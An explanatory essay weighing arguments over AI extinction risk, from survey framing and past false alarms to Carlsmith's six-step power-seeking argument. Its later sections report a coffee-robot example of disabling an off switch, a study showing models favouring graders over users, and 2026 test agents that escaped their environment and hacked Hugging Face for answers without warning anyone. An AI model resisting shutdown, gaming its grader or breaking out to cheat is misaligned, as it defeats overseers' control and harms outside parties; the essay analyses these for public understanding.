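Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and was asked to answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Psychologists call this effect anchoring,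 because people's estimates shift toward numbers they have just seen.

AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that it is not obvious which group gave the better answer. Lightning deaths are also an anchor, and a very low one. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not, which is hard to explain if a little reflection reduces people's estimates to almost nothing. These are reasonable answers to the claim that 5% really means one in millions, but the 5% still cannot be precise, because it depends so heavily on the format of the question.

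Temperament may also play a part. In the 2022 tournament, people who thought the risk from AI was high tended to think the same of engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Pessimism would produce that pattern, but so would a considered belief that civilisation is fragile.

People may simply repeat a number that is already in circulation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. The 10% in the title matches a figure that appears constantly in the debate. The models learned from text that includes this debate, so their answers are better evidence of what people write about AI than of what AI will do.

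#### Worried people in a worrying field

People who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, go to talks about it and sign letters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member at a public event on existential risk at Harvard put the risk between 40% and 60% before the speakers began. Safety researchers' estimates deserve some suspicion for the same reason, since someone who thought the risk was 0.01% would probably have chosen other work.

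The same suspicion applies much less to AI researchers in general. Only about 10% of the respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate was at least 5% in both industry and universities. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a reason not to build it, and some leave.

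People who aren't paid by AI companies also worry about a catastrophe. Alexander points out that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, have warned of disaster while outside the major companies. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers. Of these, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. The sample is small and respondents chose their own limits, but few of them had careers in AI safety to defend.

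#### The missing base rate

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. Nobody has built a superintelligence before, so forecasters have to decide which past events are similar enough to use, and that choice can determine their estimate.

One could begin with the survival of our species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without dying out. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of extinction in the next century at

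1 / (3,000 + 2) ≈ 0.03%

But no AI existed in any of those centuries, so the calculation is much less informative about new inventions than about volcanoes. A forecaster who starts with past technologies, none of which has wiped us out, could also arrive at a low figure. One who starts with what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species spread across their territory might arrive at a high one. Each choice assumes an answer to the main question in the dispute, whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a rival. Some forecasters try to avoid the problem by breaking the path to disaster into steps and estimating each one, but the steps have no base rates either.

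#### Refusing to give a number

It would be tempting to say nothing, but governments and companies have to act, and AI Impacts argues that their policies are bets on the future whether or not anyone states the odds. Suppose that a safety rule would cost 8,000 lives by delaying new medicines, and would halve the risk of extinction for eight billion people. If only expected deaths matter, the rule is worth having whenever that risk is above 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000:

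8,000 / (0.5 × 8,000,000,000) = 0.000002

A minister who rejects the rule because the risk is too small implicitly puts it below 1 in 500,000, even if the minister thinks all such numbers are nonsense. But a decision shows only whether someone puts the risk above or below that threshold, and it doesn't show even that if they rejected the rule because they thought it would not work.

This reply defends rough probabilities but not exact ones. There is no agreed way to combine the existing estimates. The two groups in the institute's experiment ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives an extremely low estimate more influence and here comes to about 1.7%. The choice of formula alone therefore changes the result about sixfold.

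The typical researcher thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, so campaigners who say that experts expect it are wrong about most of them. Politicians who call the danger a hoax have even less support from people who have studied it or who forecast for a living. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, many public warnings far overstate the risk, as the critics say, but the expected loss is still about 30 million lives.

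## Do past false alarms and commercial motives discredit the warnings?

Some critics judge the people who warn about AI rather than the technology. They say that people who predicted catastrophes in the past were mostly wrong, and that many of those warning about AI today work for companies with products to sell. These are good reasons to ask for evidence, but people with a poor record or a selfish motive can still be right. The critics also have failed predictions and financial interests of their own.

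### A century of doom

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) treats fear of AI as the latest in a long series of such fears. After the heavy use of chemical weapons in the First World War, the British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. In Mueller's account, alarm then shifted to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI.

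In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis lists past false alarms, including peak oil and a 1964 claim in the New Republic that the world had entered an age of famine. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds toxic pollution and the exhaustion of natural resources.

Mueller's first example is a strange one, because the next war did come and killed tens of millions of Europeans. The prediction was exaggerated, since armies hardly used gas and European civilisation survived, but it correctly warned of a catastrophe.

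The nuclear example is harder to interpret, because the absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the danger was small, just as a few years of survival are weak evidence against a 10% forecast. Governments also worked hard to avoid nuclear war. Mueller quotes with approval a New York Times editorial that said "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If such restraint prevented a nuclear war, that supports deciding to restrain AI, as the campaigners want.

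Mueller finds today's alarmists "more cagey" than Morgenthau. If humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say that they were 90% right. That is a fair complaint about any single forecast. But modest probabilities also make a list of failures less damning. Suppose that ten unrelated warnings each gave a 10% chance of disaster, and that all ten were accurate. The chance that none of the disasters would happen is

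0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Ten false alarms in a row would therefore be unsurprising. The historical record counts heavily against people who were certain, as Morgenthau was, and only slightly against people who put the risk at 10%.

### The millennium bug

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, engineers feared that banks, power grids and airlines would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and rewriting the faulty code.

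The Y2K bug caused very little harm. An American ground station could not process images from spy satellites for several hours. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People who had repaired the code said their work had prevented a disaster, but sceptics said the bug had never threatened to cause one.

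One way to tell a false alarm from a prevented disaster is to look at places that did little to prepare. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that barely prepared for the Y2K bug came through almost as well as those that prepared thoroughly. The comparison is imperfect, because poorer countries had fewer old computers and many were running imported software that its makers had already fixed. But it suggests that the bug was real, that the predictions of collapse were much too gloomy and that some of the money was wasted.

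Nobody could make the same comparison for superintelligence, because a system that escaped control in one country would endanger all the others. Engineers in the 1990s also knew when the danger would come, and could set a test machine's clock forward to see what broke.

### The population bomb

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade killed millions, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than he predicted. Lewis recalls that writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has more than 8 billion, who eat better on average.

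Ehrlich was right that the population was growing fast enough to double in 35 years, at about 2% a year, but he misjudged how people would respond. Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat was already spreading through India and Pakistan when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Birth rates then fell across most of the world.

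Borlaug did this work because he feared hunger, and when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 he said that it had only gained time. In that sense people prevented a disaster. A warning that something will happen unless we act may be right even if it never happens, but Ehrlich had said that no programme could prevent the disaster, so he was still wrong. The fear also did harm. In the mid-1970s the Indian government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure.

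Most warnings about AI are conditional. Marcus Williams's 70% chance of extinction, for example, assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, leaves open the option of not building one.

The population scare is still the best historical case for the critics. A well-informed scientist projected a real trend forward and underestimated how well people would adapt, which is what Yann LeCun thinks the pessimists are doing with AI. But farmers had years to change their seeds, and other countries could help when one had a bad harvest.

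### Warnings that were right

Lists of false alarms leave out the warnings that proved correct. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public noticed. American health officials found no good reason to prohibit it. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

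The warning about the ozone layer differs from those on Mueller's list because measurements can show that people averted the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. The amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere later fell, and the ozone began to recover.

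Lewis even counts a warning about pandemics as a false alarm. In 2019 a pundit said the next one would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, and Lewis objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But that figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, and vaccines prevented millions more. The pundit may have overstated the toll, but a pandemic did come within about a year of the warning.

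*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) also draws on the pandemic. Covid was a real danger, so the comparison does little to show that the danger from AI is imaginary, but Lind's argument is mainly about the response. He thinks that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He points out that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, both take roughly this view. They could be right even if AI is very dangerous, as long as courts can punish those responsible for the harm afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction.

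A forecaster who starts from Mueller's list will expect the AI warnings to fail, while one who starts from lead and ozone will take them seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes critics who group AI doom with the prophecies because it sounds "closer to a religion than research". But it is more like the ozone warning of 1974 in that specialists have described how the harm could happen and have seen parts of the process in experiments, though nobody has observed the disaster itself. However, other laboratories could check the chemistry behind the CFC warning, and nobody has a comparable calculation that leads from today's models to extinction. The people who build AI also have no special expertise in how societies respond to a threat, which is what Ehrlich got wrong. Past alarms show that it would be a mistake to dismiss or believe every warning, but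 we can't derive the probability of an AI catastrophe from them.

### Failed predictions about AI

The sceptics' record on AI itself is poor. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 the two took part in a debate with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander writes that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question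 about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow.

These mistakes weaken any argument that relies on AI staying stupid. They weaken Pinker's main argument, that a clever machine need not want power, much less. They also make Alexander's position more plausible without proving it, since correctly predicting that machines would become capable is different from predicting that they would kill people.

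People who worry about AI have made bad predictions too. In 2016, before he began campaigning about the risk of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, American hospitals were short of radiologists. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fears about GPT-2 concerned spam and fake news, not extinction, but the episode gave critics a reason to discount later warnings from AI companies.

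Pinker thinks another test is close. *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write, came out in April 2025 and gave 2027 as the single most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, though its writers' median dates were later. Pinker noted in late November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. But in the version of the scenario that ends in extinction, the machines don't release biological weapons until mid-2030. The failure of such AI to arrive in 2027 would therefore be evidence against the timetable, but only weak evidence that the ending is wrong.

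### Is alarm good for business?

Many critics suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising. Pitcher (2026) writes in *AI alarmism is all too human* that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us all, because scare stories attract attention and investment. Saying that a model could destroy humanity also makes it sound capable enough for business tasks such as accounting.

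A second suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. If the government decides that AI is too dangerous for most people to build, a few large firms may be left with the whole market. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would be an obvious target for restrictions. Basu reported that David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September 2026 that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to growing competition from open-source AI.

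Alexander replies that AI company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. The record of the debate runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. His 2026 call to slow frontier AI development is close to what he said then.

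Some people have also risked or given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September, so if September's warnings were an attempt to raise them, they didn't work that morning.

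This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that nobody profits from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol when the shops were closed. Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay applies the comparison to AI, with company bosses as the bootleggers. The same person can be both, since Amodei may fully believe his warnings and still run a company that would benefit from rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

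Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. He thinks the industry now seems to believe the myth itself, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. The myth may explain why journalists put so few hard questions to Coxon and Evan Hubinger. But Ball also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were giving such warnings years ago. Neither ran an AI company, so the industry didn't invent these warnings, though it may have amplified them.

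The dispute over CFCs and the ozone layer shows why motives are a poor guide to facts. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, disputed the science for years. It began to support international limits in 1986, when it was working on substitutes it could sell once the cheaper gases were gone. Anyone who judged the science by DuPont's interests would have had to change their mind that year, although the chemistry was the same. A company's motives are more useful as a reason to examine the rules it asks for, including whether they apply to its own products and whether a newcomer could comply with them.

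### Money on both sides

People who dismiss the risk have financial interests as well. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and Jensen Huang's sells AI chips. Even LeCun, whose doubts are scientific and long-standing, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander points out.

Their side has also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs with this backing aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. In February 2026, Anthropic promised $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. *Anthropic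 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

AI companies, executives and investors have contributed more than $180 million for the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from both donors who want more regulation and donors who want less.

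The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, for and against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature, was running for Congress and lost in June. Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on that election and had $34 million left. It had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

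Brockman's political spending is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture theory. If OpenAI's leaders were warning of disaster to obtain strict rules, we would not expect its president to finance a campaign against politicians who write them. His spending does suggest that the company's public concern has limits. Sam Altman said in September that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks, but by then Brockman's network had helped to defeat Bores. Anthropic fits the theory better, since its donations and its warnings both favour regulation, although a company that sincerely believed its warnings would also support regulation.

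Sacks is right that the campaigners have wealthy supporters. Politico reported in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. So a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of some sort exists, but so does a well-funded network against regulation, and if funding discredits one side's arguments, it also discredits the other's. Hinton, Pinker and Mueller have no AI companies to protect, yet Hinton disagrees with the other two as sharply as people with such companies disagree with each other.

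### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics who make this argument are often worried about AI themselves, but fear that talk of extinction takes attention away from biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026) says that people who blindly believe the doom advocates will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.

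Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, present harms or benefits, or to a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

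Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

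One result does suggest that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses tested, this drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third and largest study found no such effect, so the drop may well have been due to chance.

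The experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both present and long-term risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and the critics are often more concerned about institutions than individuals, because a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the result leaves open the effect on funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. Khan made a complaint of this kind when she said that debates over new legal regimes should not distract from enforcing the laws that already apply to AI. There is also evidence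 that the two concerns can help each other in politics, since the Sanders data centre bill combines AI safety, jobs and electricity prices in one proposal.

#### Does it make people give up?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that constant predictions of doom encourage fatalism, because people who think the world is ending have little reason to improve it. He repeats the charge in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), suggesting that AI doomerism "may be counterproductive".

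The book cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. That is only a correlation, and people who were already gloomy might give both answers. The survey also found much wider agreement, among almost 80% of all respondents, that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future. Many respondents must have agreed with both statements, so the survey is poor evidence that fear makes people passive.

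Better support comes from campaigners who believe in the danger themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children worked best. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to picture a danger that nobody has experienced. The result shows that extinction is a weak recruiting message, but not that it makes people give up. Coxon's warning moved some people to act, including the PauseAI volunteers who organised an emergency protest.

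## Could AI escape human control and destroy humanity?

An AI that people could no longer stop or correct may be possible, but nobody has built one. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers while working on routine tests, which weakens the common reassurance that a machine would need a desire for power before it could do harm on its own. These incidents do not show that an AI could take over the world. Even an AI that took over might not kill everyone, because that would be very hard to do.

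### The argument in six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, set out the case for worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided it into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the claims before it were true:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking. These systems will also make plans and understand what power would let them do (65%).
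2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
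6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives the chance that all of them are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, but warned that the figure was unstable. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

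Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that multiplying many steps tends to make a danger look too small, because the steps are linked. Suppose that keeping AI under control is either hard or easy, with equal probability. Suppose also that three steps towards disaster each have an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three happen is more than twice that:

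(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 0.26

Carlsmith avoids the simple form of this mistake, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier claims are true. But it is hard to fully imagine a world in which they are, so his later probabilities could still be too low. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six claims were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. When he reduced the argument to three claims, he again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps did not distort the result, because he was already used to his original figures.

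Carlsmith also had reasons to suspect his estimate was too high. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

The first two claims look much stronger now than they did in 2021. Companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts. Whether any current model meets Carlsmith's full definition is debatable, but his estimate of 65% by 2070 looks too low. In the table, we treat both claims as certain, first with Carlsmith's other figures and then with those of an imaginary sceptic.

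| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | First two claims granted | Imaginary sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 20% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
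| **Chance of all six** | **about 5%** | **about 10%** | **about 0.1%** |

The sceptic rates three of the claims as three to eight times less likely than Carlsmith does, and ends up with a risk about a hundred times smaller than his would now be. The sceptic's estimate is close to the median of 0.12% among the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, though they were estimating a slightly different risk. Two people who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

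MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Even if Carlsmith's first two claims were certain, the other four would need probabilities averaging about 84% for an existential catastrophe to be more likely than not. MIRI thinks the probabilities are that high, but there is little evidence for the later claims.

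### Does intelligence bring a will to power?

Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a will to dominate. He has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase that one reader criticises in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans seek status and power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas AI has no such history.

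Jerry Kaplan, who earned a doctorate in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan says people fear machines will come alive, realise that humans are exploiting them and rise up. He calls this "complete and absolute nonsense".

Kaplan may be right about that story, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on it. His six claims do not require an AI to be conscious, resent people or enjoy power. Having a goal means only that the AI tends to choose actions that bring about a particular result, as a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate.

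The argument does rely on two ideas about goals. One is the orthogonality thesis, associated with Nick Bostrom, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to discover that it ought to win or reduce poverty.

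Pinker agrees with part of this argument. In *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that goals are separate from intelligence. If so, intelligence alone would not make a machine want to dominate us or care about us. Orthogonality therefore makes a dangerous superintelligence possible, but not necessarily probable, because training might reliably produce decent goals.

The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that the same things are useful for many different goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists self-preservation, resources, better thinking and keeping one's present goals. Self-preservation is useful because an AI that no longer exists cannot achieve any goal.

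Stuart Russell's example is a robot that someone has told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. Suppose that its training gives it 100 points for delivering the coffee, that there is a 10% chance of someone switching it off on the way, and that it can disable the switch. Disabling it raises the expected score by

0.10 × 100 = 10 points

If the penalty for touching the off switch is less than 10 points, a robot that maximises its score will disable the switch, even though nobody has given it a will to survive or a desire to dominate.

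In the same example, LeCun thinks engineers should set the penalty at 1,000 points so that the robot leaves the switch alone. He wants to build AI that can only pursue objectives its designers have chosen, within limits they have built in. But a robot in the real world has far more options than touching one switch, and its designers would need to penalise every harmful one without making the robot useless.

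The example is also simpler than any real AI. Arepo, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) that the concept is too vague to have made real predictions and that people in AI safety rely on it too much. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards protecting those desires and keeping their options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

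There are good objections to the claim that nearly any superintelligence would try to seize the world. An AI with a short, limited task has little use for an army or a bank account, and companies do not pick their models' goals at random. To predict what a particular AI will do, researchers have to study how its makers trained it and how it behaves. But the weaker claim that access, money and freedom from interruption help with many tasks is hard to deny, and it is reason enough to test AIs for power-seeking.

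#### Is there a limit to machine intelligence?

Pinker also says people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In his October 2026 letter, Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of the human level. He adds that intelligence behaves somewhat like a single quantity in practice. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. AI models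 that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics better, often without special training in those skills.

Alexander has the stronger argument about how capable AI can become. His reply also gives reason not to assume that a machine will remain harmless because it is bad at something important. But Pinker is right that thinking can't replace every experiment. A superintelligence would still have to build machines, wait for chemical reactions and discover that some of its plans don't work. These constraints matter a great deal for how quickly an AI could gain power, though they have little bearing on whether it might seek it.

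### Can engineers design and test the danger away?

Pinker finds it odd to imagine people brilliant enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. LeCun likewise expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made other machines safe, by improving the design over many years.

Developers build a modern AI by training a large network on examples and rewarding the behaviour they like. They do not write its goals in directly, so the network may learn something slightly different from what they meant. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Pinker would answer that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. It probably would, but it might not act on that understanding, just as a student can know what a teacher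 wants the class to learn and still study only for the exam.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) tested whether AI models behave like that student. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They took copies from different stages of one course of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results. They taught each copy that the grader of its work wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in training sided with the grader more often.

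This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to seek approval from whatever scores it, even when the people it serves want something else. It supports Carlsmith's claim that alignment is difficult. But the experiment covered a single training run, and the safety training that companies add before release might reduce the effect. Seeking high scores is also very different from seeking to rule the world, though such a model would be more dangerous if it could take control of the scoring.

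However, engineers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. The first is much easier to build, because its makers can also limit its abilities and restrict where they use it. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and thought that strong training against power-seeking might do much to prevent it. This is partly why he gave only a 40% probability to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build.

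His argument therefore already allows for the design and testing that Pinker and LeCun have in mind. They may be right that these will work, but the fact that engineers usually test their products does not establish that, especially when competition gives them reasons to hurry, and the events of 2026 began during tests.

### What the rogue agents did

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment.

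According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble started in May, when agents began using a store of software packages on the company's internal network to communicate with one another, which nobody had intended. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. Agents later used a previously unknown flaw in it to get out of their environment, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. The unreleased model was responsible for most of this.

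*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a shared message board. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous website that explains the affair, about 700 of the 1,206 agents in its data appear to have taken part in the attack. In at least twenty cases, an agent considered in its written reasoning whether it should take part in this or other cheating, and METR found no sign that any of them tried to warn a human.

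Experts disagree about whether the agents had "gone rogue". In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says they had not, because OpenAI asked them to do something and they did it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the term fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and points out that hacking another company was clearly off limits. They mostly agree about what happened, and neither thinks the agents had developed a malicious purpose of their own.

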